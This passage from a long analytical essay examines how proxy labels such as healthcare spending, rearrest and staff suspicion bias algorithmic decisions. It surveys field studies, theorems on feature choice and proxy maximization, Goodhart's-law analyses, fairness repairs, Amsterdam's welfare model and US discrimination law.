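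Among the 20% of patients most likely to take part, 19.0% of those in the programme returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of those under usual care. At 180 days the rates were 53.2% and 66.2%, but this difference was not statistically significant. These patients had been in hospital less often than the average participant and were less likely to be homeless, but they had more chronic lung disease, kidney disease and diabetes. Whether they were needier than the rest depends on how need is measured.

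This reanalysis is weak evidence that benefit varies between patients. The group contained only 156 people, and the researchers examined several outcomes and many ways of narrowing the sample after the main result was known. Several of the researchers work for the Camden Coalition.

### Ranking patients by predicted savings

Some programmes had already begun to choose patients by predicted benefit. Community Care of North Carolina, which supports people on Medicaid, introduced an "impactability" score in August 2015. DuBard and Jackson (2018), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, describe how the organisation, where they both worked, built a later version:

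1. They used the records of 14,839 patients who had not been offered care management to model how much a patient would spend over six months without it.
2. They used this model to estimate the expected spending of 23,455 patients who had received care management, and compared it with actual spending.
3. They fitted another model to predict the difference from what was on record before the programme began.

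The strongest predictors were whether patients took their regular medication and whether they used more care than their illnesses would explain. Diagnoses mattered less. Even among diabetic patients on dialysis, only 11% scored high enough for priority.

DuBard and Jackson then estimated how much the programme would save if it chose 5,000 patients in different ways.

| How the programme chooses patients | Estimated saving per patient over six months |
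|---|---|
| Highest impactability scores | $5,922 |
| Most emergency visits | $2,748 |
| Most hospital admissions | $2,178 |
| Highest risk scores | $1,650 |
| At random from patients with a preventable visit | $1,470 |

The $5,922 is probably too high, because the researchers tested the score on the same patients they had used to build it. The method would favour patients whose spending happened to fall, even if the programme had not caused the fall. That problem does not affect the comparison between choosing patients by risk score and choosing them at random, where the difference was only $180. That small difference is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the patients at highest risk gain most. However, all the estimates are uncertain, because the programme's staff tended to choose sicker patients rather than assigning patients at random.

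Measuring benefit in dollars also repeats the fault in the hospital algorithm. Patient B in the earlier example had no car and missed appointments. If a nurse arranged transport, B would see doctors more often and might become healthier, but spending on B's care could rise. The impactability score would then count the programme as a failure for B, even if B's health had improved.

### A field test of risk against predicted benefit

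Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, measured benefit as a reduction in hospital and emergency visits instead of spending. They compared two ways of ranking 9,266 Medicaid patients at clinics in Washington State. Waymark, a care management company, ran the programme, and its staff helped patients with medication, appointments, insurance problems, therapy, food and housing.

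From May to August 2024, all the clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September one group of clinics, with 4,694 patients, switched to ranking by predicted benefit, while the others, with 4,572, kept ranking by risk. Staff received monthly lists of patients without knowing which method had produced them.

The benefit model was a causal forest, a method that repeatedly divides past patients into groups to find where an intervention made the most difference. It compared patients who had taken part in the programme with similar patients who had not, and estimated how much taking part would reduce each new patient's visits. Both groups of clinics considered only the 30% of patients at highest risk. The study therefore tested ranking by benefit only among high-risk patients, and cannot show what would happen if a programme also considered lower-risk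 patients who might benefit more.

The researchers subtracted the change in visits at clinics that did not switch from the change at clinics that did, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups. They found that ranking by benefit led to 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months (95% confidence interval 72 to 113), where a member-month is one person enrolled for one month. They expected 187.5 visits without the switch, so the estimated reduction was about half.

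Only 20.4% of the patients in the top third of one model's ranking were also in the top third of the other's. Two doctors who reviewed the rankings found that the benefit model gave high ranks to patients with newer illnesses, fewer chronic conditions, refused prescriptions or recent social problems such as losing reliable access to food. The risk model ranked patients higher if they had many chronic conditions and frequent past visits.

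Two repairs for the spending label therefore conflict. Training on chronic conditions, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, moves patients with many illnesses up the list, while ranking by benefit moved many of them down. A hospital that agrees spending was the wrong target still has to decide whether the sickest patients have a claim to help even when others would gain more from it.

Sheth and colleagues found no significant differences in the effect by race. The estimated reduction was 64.7 visits for Black patients, 82.4 for Hispanic patients and 106.1 for White patients. The margins of error were too wide to rule out a meaningful racial difference.

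The size of the overall effect is a reason for caution, because the clinics were not randomised. Waymark and the clinics' managers chose which ones would switch, partly based on which were ready and had enough past data. If something else improved at those clinics in September, its effect would be attributed to the new ranking. The researchers calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it was associated with both the switch and the number of visits by a factor of about 1.5. They consider that substantial, but a difference of that size between clinics seems plausible.

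The programme's contact with patients also does not readily explain the whole effect. Only about 31% of patients had a completed meeting or call with staff. Among these patients, ranking by benefit was associated with 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months, which accounts for about 64 of the overall reduction of 92.4. The other 28 would have to come from patients who had no completed meeting or call. Both estimates are uncertain, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers also found no significant change among lower-risk patients whom the programme did not contact, which is evidence against a general improvement at the clinics that switched. A trial that randomly assigned clinics or patients would provide stronger evidence.

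All but one of the researchers work for Waymark and hold stock options in it, and the company could profit from the algorithm. Health plans also pay for the programme out of the money they save when patients make fewer acute visits. Waymark therefore has a financial reason to choose this outcome, whether or not it matters most to patients.

Acute visits are also a proxy for health, but a closer one than total spending, because a new prescription or a visit to a family doctor does not count against the programme. But a seriously ill patient who stays at home still counts as a success, much as patient B's low spending counted as good health. A model trained on these visits also gives no weight to relief from pain or depression unless that relief keeps the patient out of hospital.

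## What the mathematics says about predicting a proxy

Every label in those experiments, including acute visits, was still a proxy. The harm a proxy does depends on how it differs from the true goal and on what people do with the predictions. More data can compensate for random differences but not systematic ones. Extra features can make a model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the goal. A system that maximizes a proxy, instead of only predicting it, can also reduce whatever the proxy leaves out.

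### A fixed gap and a random error

Let Y be the true goal, such as medical need, and Y′ the label, such as spending. To put them on one scale, measure need in dollars, as what an equally ill patient in group A would cost. In the invented example of groups A and B, every patient in group B cost $1,800 less than an equally ill patient in group A. With d for that gap,

Y′ = Y in group A, and Y′ = Y − d in group B

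Now suppose that a score R is calibrated for the label, so that patients with a score of r have an average label of r in both groups. Adding back the missing d gives their average need:

E[Y | R = r, group A] = r

E[Y | R = r, group B] = r + d

At every score, patients in group B need d more care than patients in group A. This result does not depend on the number of patients or the type of model. It holds for a perfect predictor of the label and for a mediocre one calibrated for the label in both groups. In the hospital data, where the gap averaged $1,801 a year, Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others, and an auditor who has only billing data cannot detect it.

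Random error behaves differently. If billing errors average zero among patients with the same features X, then E[Y′ | X] = E[Y | X], and the best predictor of the label is also the best predictor of the goal. Suppose a developer estimates the average need of n similar patients in group B from their bills, which vary with standard deviation σ. Then

expected squared error = σ²/n + d²

With σ at $6,000, the random part of the error is typically about $600 for 100 patients and $60 for 10,000. The $1,800 gap is the same in both cases.

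Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, prove a more general version of this result for linear regression. Label errors uncorrelated with the features and the true outcome leave the expected regression coefficients unchanged. Errors correlated with the features generally distort the coefficients, so the model errs in the same direction for people with similar features.

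Yes-or-no labels are a partial exception, because random mistakes in them do not average out to zero. If clerks record the wrong answer for a random 10% of cases, a true risk of 5% looks like 14%. But patients' ranking by risk stays the same, so a hospital that fills a fixed number of places would still choose the same patients as it would with correct labels.

### How the gap gets into the score

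The derivation assumed calibration in both groups, which a model can achieve only if its features carry enough information about group membership. With the same fixed gap, the best prediction of the label is

E[Y′ | X] = E[Y | X] − d × P(group B | X)

If the features carry no information about group, the last term is the same for everyone and the ranking by need is correct. Predictions for members of group B are lower by the full d if the features reveal group perfectly. The hospital algorithm did not use race, but Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so its other features must have captured most of the difference in spending.

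Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this mechanism on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth, then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points. They trained models to predict the biased label from text embeddings, lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a document.

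To measure bias, they rewrote each application to look as if it came from a man and then from a woman, and compared the two predictions. Their formula for the average difference is

bias = bias without the altered labels + 2b × (change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male)

Rewriting an application changed that probability by 91.2 percentage points, so the embeddings carried nearly all of the added bias into the predictions. With the original scores, the model favoured women by 0.67 points. With b at 2.5, the formula gives a bias of about 3.9 points in favour of men, and the measured values matched the formula almost exactly. If the programme had admitted the top 20% by predicted score, it would have taken almost no women.

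After names, pronouns and other gendered words were removed from the applications, a model could still distinguish men from women with an AUC of 0.81 using embeddings of the redacted text.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every feature they have, on the assumption that it will ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can fail when the label is a proxy. They compare a simple model, which predicts the label from features X, with a complex model that also uses Z. If Ŷ is the complex model's prediction, their Theorem 1 says that

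error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

Here error means the mean squared error in predicting the true goal Y, Var is variance and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise and fall together. The difference between the first two terms on the right measures how much Z improves predictions of the label, and it is never negative. Z therefore improves predictions of the goal only if the covariance term outweighs that difference. The more Z helps predict the label, the more closely the complex model's predictions must follow the goal for Z to be worth including.

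For a single feature with a linear effect, the theorem implies that including the feature improves predictions of the goal only if its association with the goal is in the same direction as its association with the label and more than half as strong. For example, if living in a heavily policed area raises the predicted chance of rearrest by 10 percentage points, including the area improves predictions of reoffending only if people who live there are more than 5 points more likely to reoffend than people elsewhere with the same other features.

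The paper's Corollary 1 shows that a linear feature makes predictions of the goal worse if, given the other features, it is uncorrelated with the goal, or is correlated with the goal and the label in opposite directions. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features never make the best prediction worse if the label differs from the goal only by independent random noise.

Policing can produce opposite correlations. In an invented example, G and H each had two arrests last year, but the police make many more arrests per offence in G's area than in H's. People in both areas commit five offences a year on average. Each person's number of offences next year will be halfway between last year's number and that average.

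| | Person G, heavily policed area | Person H, lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Offences that lead to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Likely offences last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.25 | 1.5 |

A model that uses the area as an input will correctly predict more arrests for G than for H, so a judge who reads the score as a risk of crime will think G is more dangerous, even though H is likely to commit more offences. A model that uses only past arrests would give them the same score, which is still wrong but less so.

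Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated a similar process in which neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. With moderate values for the other links, heavy policing has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending among people with the same past arrests. If neighbourhood has a strong enough effect on behaviour, the covariance with offending becomes positive and including neighbourhood helps.

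The researchers then used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knows who actually reoffended, the researchers simulated offending under different assumptions. The simpler model predicted simulated offending better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the fuller model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Rearrest data cannot show which assumption is true, so a developer has to justify the choice of features with other evidence about policing and crime.

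The health-care data allow a more direct test because they include a measure of need. Using the synthetic version of the hospital's records, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future spending. The complex model used 150 features covering current health, past spending and demographics, including race, while the simple model used only the 128 features on current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model would enrol went on to have at least three chronic conditions. At every programme size, the simple model would have enrolled more of these patients and more Black patients, although both models were trained on the same flawed label.

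That result gives some support to Milliman's decision to drop past spending from its inputs. But the experiment removed demographics at the same time, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping past spending. The hospital algorithm already excluded race, so it might have improved less.

Islev and colleagues found the same pattern in admissions. With the programme's staff, they drew up 396 measures of essays, work history, references and grades, and had language models score each application on them. Predictive models that used only these measures were less accurate on the biased label than models that used text embeddings, alone or alongside the measures, but they were the most accurate at predicting the officers' original scores.

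The test favoured the method, because the researchers had added the bias themselves and had built the measures with the same staff whose scores counted as the truth. Relevant features can also carry bias. Islev and colleagues point out that if women do more public service and the label undervalues women, a model may learn to give public service too little weight.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found across several datasets that label bias caused more discrimination when the other features predicted group membership well. Removing the features most correlated with group could reduce that discrimination. On two datasets where those correlations were weak, even the most severe label bias tested made no significant difference.

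Removing a feature also discards any information it carries about the goal. In the arrest example, Mikhaeil and colleagues predicted offending more accurately by keeping neighbourhood as a feature and modelling how offences lead to arrests, though this requires good prior knowledge of that process.

### Maximizing a proxy that leaves something out

So far the model has only predicted, while its users decided what to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system that changes the world to make a proxy as large as possible. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which people value. The proxy includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum. In symbols, the system solves

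maximize proxy(s₁, …, s_J), subject to cost(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0 and each sᵢ ≥ its minimum bᵢ

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not yet have been at its maximum.

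The paper's main example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true goal is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 for each and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the true goal rose at first and later fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

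Low values for the missing attributes do not always make the world worse overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a second theorem. Its main condition is compactness, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the value of the true goal below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

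The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is the wrong condition, and illustrates the problem with two attributes, x and y. The true goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither attribute can be negative, and resources impose the limit

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The goal is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, which gives a total of 6.64. A system that maximizes x lowers y to zero. Since 2^0 = 1, x can then rise until 2^x = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25. Whether people end up worse off depends on where they started. The second row of the table assumes the system raises x as far as it can before it starts lowering y.

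| | Start at x = 3, y = 3 | Start at x = 2, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Goal just before y has to fall | 6.58 | 6 |
| Goal when the proxy is at its maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Overall change | −1.75 | +0.25 |

Compactness holds in both columns, but in the second, people gain from maximizing the proxy. The theorem guarantees harm only if y can fall far enough, and here y cannot fall below zero. Neth argues that this makes compactness too weak to explain when proxies fail. It is also too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too. For example, one can rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others, and maximizing x will still lead from (3, 3) to a worse state.

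Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that is best for the true goal, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some missing attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state that puts it at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

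Both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, and both lead to a final state about 2.4 below the best one. Only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because the best state with y at zero has a total of 4.25, which is below the total of 6 at (3, 3) but above the total of 4 at the other starting point.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it explicitly assumes that losing the missing attribute would make things worse than they are now. But it turns a technical condition into a question people can investigate, which is whether the worst plausible value of what the proxy omits would outweigh everything that could be gained on the proxy. Neth thinks it often would, because the present state of the world is usually at least somewhat balanced.

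Like the original model, Neth's conditions describe where a system ends up but not how soon it gets there, and they don't account for people reacting strategically. The proof also assumes the system can keep trading the missing attributes for the ones in the proxy, but many deployed systems only rank people for a fixed number of places and have much less control over the world.

### Goodhart's law

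In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure can become less reliable because people change their behaviour to score well. This can also happen when nobody changes their behaviour, because selecting the cases with the highest proxy values picks many in which the proxy overstates the goal.

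El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse selection with a simple equation:

proxy = goal + discrepancy

The paper mostly assumes that the discrepancy between proxy and goal is independent of the goal. It then examines whether proxy and goal are still correlated among the cases with the highest proxy values. The answer depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, which produces more extreme values than a bell curve, stricter selection eventually stops improving the goal. The paper calls this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal, and stricter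 selection makes the goal worse.

The discrepancy between proxy and goal would be extreme for patients who each receive a single $400,000 treatment and then need little further care. A hospital that enrolled only its few most expensive patients might select mostly people like these. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough limit on selection for such cases. If the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% may be harmful. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits do not apply when the discrepancies follow a bell curve, so a high correlation in the whole population is weak evidence about the top few per cent unless one also knows how the discrepancies are distributed.

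In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the correlation between proxy and goal still fades as the cut-off rises, but the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form. For example, if the two are independent and the goal's variance is four times the discrepancy's, raising a high cut-off by one point raises the average goal by about 0.8 points. They also construct a case in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting ever higher proxy values drives the goal towards its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already described a worst case in which the expected goal falls without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls that case catastrophic.

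The spending label was wrong before anyone optimized it, because Black patients already had lower bills than equally ill White patients. They were also sicker than White patients with the same score, at ordinary scores as well as the highest ones. In the fixed-gap derivation, d appears without any selection or change in behaviour. An auditor can therefore find label bias by comparing the label with a measure of the goal in a random sample of old records. The effects of selection may be visible only among the highest scores in those records, and gaming appears only once people know, or can guess, what the system rewards.

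A stricter cut-off can still make the consequences of label bias more unequal. Suppose need follows the same bell curve in groups A and B, but the label understates group B's need by half a standard deviation. A cut-off one standard deviation above group A's average admits 15.9% of group A and 6.7% of group B, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. At two standard deviations, the figures are 2.3% and 0.6%, or 3.7 to 1. The label's error is the same at both cut-offs, and a lower cut-off would reduce the inequality without removing it.

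### Which deployed systems fit which model

The hospital's spending score fits the fixed-gap case most closely, although the real gap was an average and varied with patients' illnesses. In court risk scores, the risk of reoffending is multiplied by the chance of arrest rather than reduced by a fixed amount, so the error in percentage points grows with the score. More data from the same police forces would not reduce this error.

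The feature-exclusion theorem applies to court scores that use neighbourhood, and probably to Epic's first sepsis model. That model took antibiotic orders as an input, and its label used them to help date the onset of sepsis, so the orders predict the label well. But hospitals wanted to find patients with sepsis that staff had not yet noticed, and those patients are unlikely to have an order. The model's poor accuracy before doctors suspected sepsis fits this explanation, but the Michigan team did not test it directly by retraining Epic's model without the orders.

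The UK's liver-allocation score omits something people value, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because it gives no weight to survival after the fifth year when two patients compete for a liver. Their first theorem does not literally apply, because the score does not push later survival to its minimum. The scheme chooses between patients and cannot trade away the later years of a patient it has chosen, and most people who survive for five years will live longer.

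Engagement-ranked feeds best fit both the omitted-attribute model and Goodhart's law. The model's trade-off applies because a feed has limited space, and a company can keep replacing useful or friendly posts with ones that attract more comments. The people who write the posts can also respond to the ranking, as political parties said they did on Facebook. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions changed its user's preferences, and found that this feedback could produce the strong form of Goodhart's law. They conclude that tests on fixed datasets are insufficient for such systems.

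## The reading as bias and the repairs it recommends

In the fixed-gap derivation, d is how much more care a patient in group B needs than a patient in group A with the same score. On the bias reading, that gap is an injustice because the hospital requires patients in group B to be sicker before it offers them the same help. Much of discrimination law starts from this view, as do many of the proposed technical repairs. But most of those repairs compare a model's predictions with its label, and the spending algorithm predicted its label about equally well for Black and White patients.

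### Equal need and unequal treatment

In the invented example, patients A and B are equally ill, but B's care costs less because B has trouble getting it. When the hospital then gives the place to A, B's existing disadvantage leads to a new one, even if nobody intends this.

Three years before the hospital audit, Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, examined how the law treats disparate impact, the disproportionate harm that a neutral-looking rule does to one group. They argued that a model can inherit past decision-makers' prejudices or reflect wider inequality even if its programmers don't intend it to. The choice of target is one way this can happen. An employer who wants "good" workers has to define "good" by something in its records, such as sales or length of service, and each definition may favour different people.

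Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider mismeasured proxies a distinct source of racial bias that algorithms can spread more widely. A commercial score repeats the same error in every hospital that buys it, so it can affect more patients than a single prejudiced doctor does.

Ruha Benjamin of Princeton University made the moral case in *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the audit. She imagines Johns Hopkins Hospital using a spending-based triage tool in 1951 on Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cancer. The tool underestimates her need, the hospital sends her home, and she dies. The real Lacks also died, after the hospital admitted her to a segregated ward. Benjamin argues that a score that ignores race can have the same result as an openly racist rule. She also objects to the audit's neutral language, writing that "Black patients do not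 'cost less,' so much as they are valued less."

The audit is strong evidence that the hospital treated patients with equal need unequally. It is weaker evidence for Benjamin's explanation, because the data could not separate racism from poverty and other obstacles to care. A hospital that wants to treat these patients equally has to change its score whatever the cause. The cause matters more for deciding what else to change. Free transport, for example, would help a patient who lives far from a clinic but not one whose doctor dismisses their pain.

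Past discrimination can make a model either harsher or more lenient toward the group that suffered it. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of judges who release Black defendants before trial only if they are safer than the White defendants they release. Courts can record missed hearings only for released defendants, so Black defendants miss fewer hearings in the data, and a model trained on that data rates Black defendants as lower risk. In the hospital case, by contrast, unequal treatment lowered the bills themselves, and the model learned to predict the lower bills.

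### Removing race and constraining the model

In 2021 a US health agency asked the public how to deal with racial bias in medical algorithms. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 42 responses. The proposals included removing race from the inputs, adding a fairness measure to the training objective, and keeping the model but setting different cut-offs.

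The spending algorithm never used race, so removing race could not have fixed it. Adding race would not have helped either, because a model that predicts spending would use it only to predict Black patients' lower bills more accurately.

Elsewhere, the effect of removing race depends on its role in the formula. An older equation for kidney function raised its estimates for Black patients. According to *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the Office for Civil Rights at the US health department (HHS), this led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. But one medical organisation told the agency that without the adjustment, the equation consistently underestimated Black patients' kidney function, which could lead doctors to start dialysis too early.

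Developers could also remove features that correlate with race, but they would have to decide where to stop. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that there is no obvious level of correlation that makes a feature worrying, or level of relevance that makes it acceptable. In the hospital data, diagnoses of kidney failure and high blood pressure carry some information about race, but they also identify the patients who need help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues improved the choice of patients in their experiment by dropping past spending and demographics, but they judged the improvement by a measure of illness.

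A fairness constraint changes the loss function. A developer might use

loss = average squared error + λ × (average error for Black patients − average error for White patients)²

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up to make the errors equal. With spending as the label, the last term was already small in the hospital algorithm, so the constraint would have changed very little.

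Another common constraint requires a model to select the same share of each group. This would have made matters worse by taking places from Black patients, because the spending algorithm already selected a larger share of them than of White patients.

The first constraint would work if it compared errors in predicting health. But a developer who has health data for the constraint could also use them as the label, and doing so removed much of the disparity in the relabelling experiments without any constraint. The result of an audit by group also depends on which outcome it compares, as Obermeyer and colleagues found when they compared spending and then health.

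### Changing the cut-off instead of the prediction

In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that a preference for fairness should change how people use predictions but not how a model estimates them. Hiding information from the model makes its ranking of people less accurate. Someone who wants to select more people from a disadvantaged group can keep the most accurate ranking and lower the cut-off for that group. In the paper's college admissions example, letting the model use race could improve both fairness and the academic performance of the students selected.

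Separate cut-offs would solve the problem in the invented example of groups A and B. The hospital would enrol members of group A with predicted spending above $7,000 and members of group B with predicted spending above $5,200. Everyone with four or more conditions would get a place, and nobody with three would.

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to labels that are biased against a group. Its example is an employer who trains a model on performance reviews and suspects that the reviews underrate some workers. As long as the reviews contain some information about productivity, the employer should still use the model and lower the cut-off for the underrated group.

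But to set the right cut-off, the employer has to know roughly how large the bias is, and it cannot learn that from the reviews alone. The model also has to rank people correctly within each group. Suppose one member of group B has five conditions but lives so far from a clinic that their care will cost only $4,800, while another has four conditions and care that will cost $6,200. The $5,200 cut-off excludes the sicker of the two. It also doesn't help a member of group A who lives just as far away.

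The advice to give a model every predictive feature seems to conflict with the theorem that an extra feature can worsen predictions of the true goal. One way to reconcile them is to limit the advice to decision-makers who know how the label departs from the goal for each kind of person. They can correct for it afterwards, so extra information does no harm. A hospital with only a score and two cut-offs cannot make that correction. Rambachan and colleagues accept that their result has limits, and cite the hospital algorithm as a case where the choice of outcome created the disparity.

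US law is another obstacle. Barocas and Selbst describe a tension in discrimination law between anticlassification, which opposes sorting people by group, and antisubordination, which aims to undo a group's disadvantage. A lower cut-off for Black patients would serve antisubordination but violate anticlassification. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so US colleges can no longer do what the 2018 example recommends.

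### Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model

Another option is to alter the training data so that the model does not learn the bias, which the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone has defended. Amsterdam tried a version of this with Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications for possible errors. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project using the city's documents, its code and tests that the city ran for the journalists.

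The model used 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender, ethnicity or similar characteristics. Its label came from past investigations, in which staff had judged whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. If the model flagged an application, investigators could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but the application was not automatically rejected.

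For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

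By the second measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and by the other three it was harder on non-Dutch applicants. The measures conflict because the label was more common in one group. For any yes-or-no flag,

F = T × p/(1 − p) × W/(1 − W)

Here p is the share of a group that the label counts as investigation-worthy, T is the share of those people whom the model flags, W is the share of flags that are wrong, and F is the last measure in the table. If p differs between two groups and the model makes mistakes, T, W and F cannot all be the same for both groups. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This goes further than the algebra, which rules out equality on all three measures at once but still allows several of them to improve.

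From the table, p works out to about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If staff had been too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, the second figure would be too high, and all the measures except the first would be wrong. None of the four measures could reveal this, because the first doesn't depend on whether a flag was right and the other three are calculated on the assumption that the staff's judgement was correct.

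The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly. It tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western nationality.

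To correct this, the city changed the weights of past cases in training. Among investigation-worthy cases, it raised the weight of Western applicants and lowered that of non-Western applicants, and it did the opposite among the remaining cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared when the city repeated the test. According to an entry in Amsterdam's public algorithm register, the model treated people more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic and assessed applications better than staff did.

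From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, but each was about as likely to find a problem as before. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the project.

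Part of the failure probably came from a cut-off that was too low for ordinary applications, which the city could have raised. More than half the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports found that the old manual process had also wrongly selected women and Dutch applicants more often, so the pilot's results may partly reflect who was applying or how investigators judged them. Because the model replaced the manual process during the pilot, the city had nothing to compare the model with.

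The three-month pilot shows that equalizing errors on old data does not guarantee equal errors on new applicants, though a single pilot cannot prove that reweighting never works. Reweighting also left the label's meaning unchanged, so the model was still predicting whom staff would find suspicious.

### What the law requires

Within a day of the hospital audit, the heads of New York's health and financial services departments responded with a letter to UnitedHealth, dated 25 October 2019, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Government Technology reports that the demand extended to any other program that might "perpetuate racially disparate impacts". According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". They also criticised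 the use of past spending to decide who gets care, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). The letter began an investigation and was not a legal ruling, but in it the regulators judged the program by its results instead of by intent and put the burden of proof on the company.

A US disparate impact case usually has three stages. The plaintiff shows that a policy disproportionately harms a group, the organisation justifies the policy, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful policy would serve the same purpose. A challenge to the spending algorithm might have failed at the first stage, because the algorithm selected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients and the harm appears only when equally ill people are compared. At the second stage, the hospital could have pointed to the algorithm's accurate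 predictions of cost. Barocas and Selbst warned that courts may accept a model as justified simply because it predicts a legitimate business outcome. Patients would have had their strongest case at the third stage, since a model trained on avoidable costs found more of those costs and selected more Black patients.

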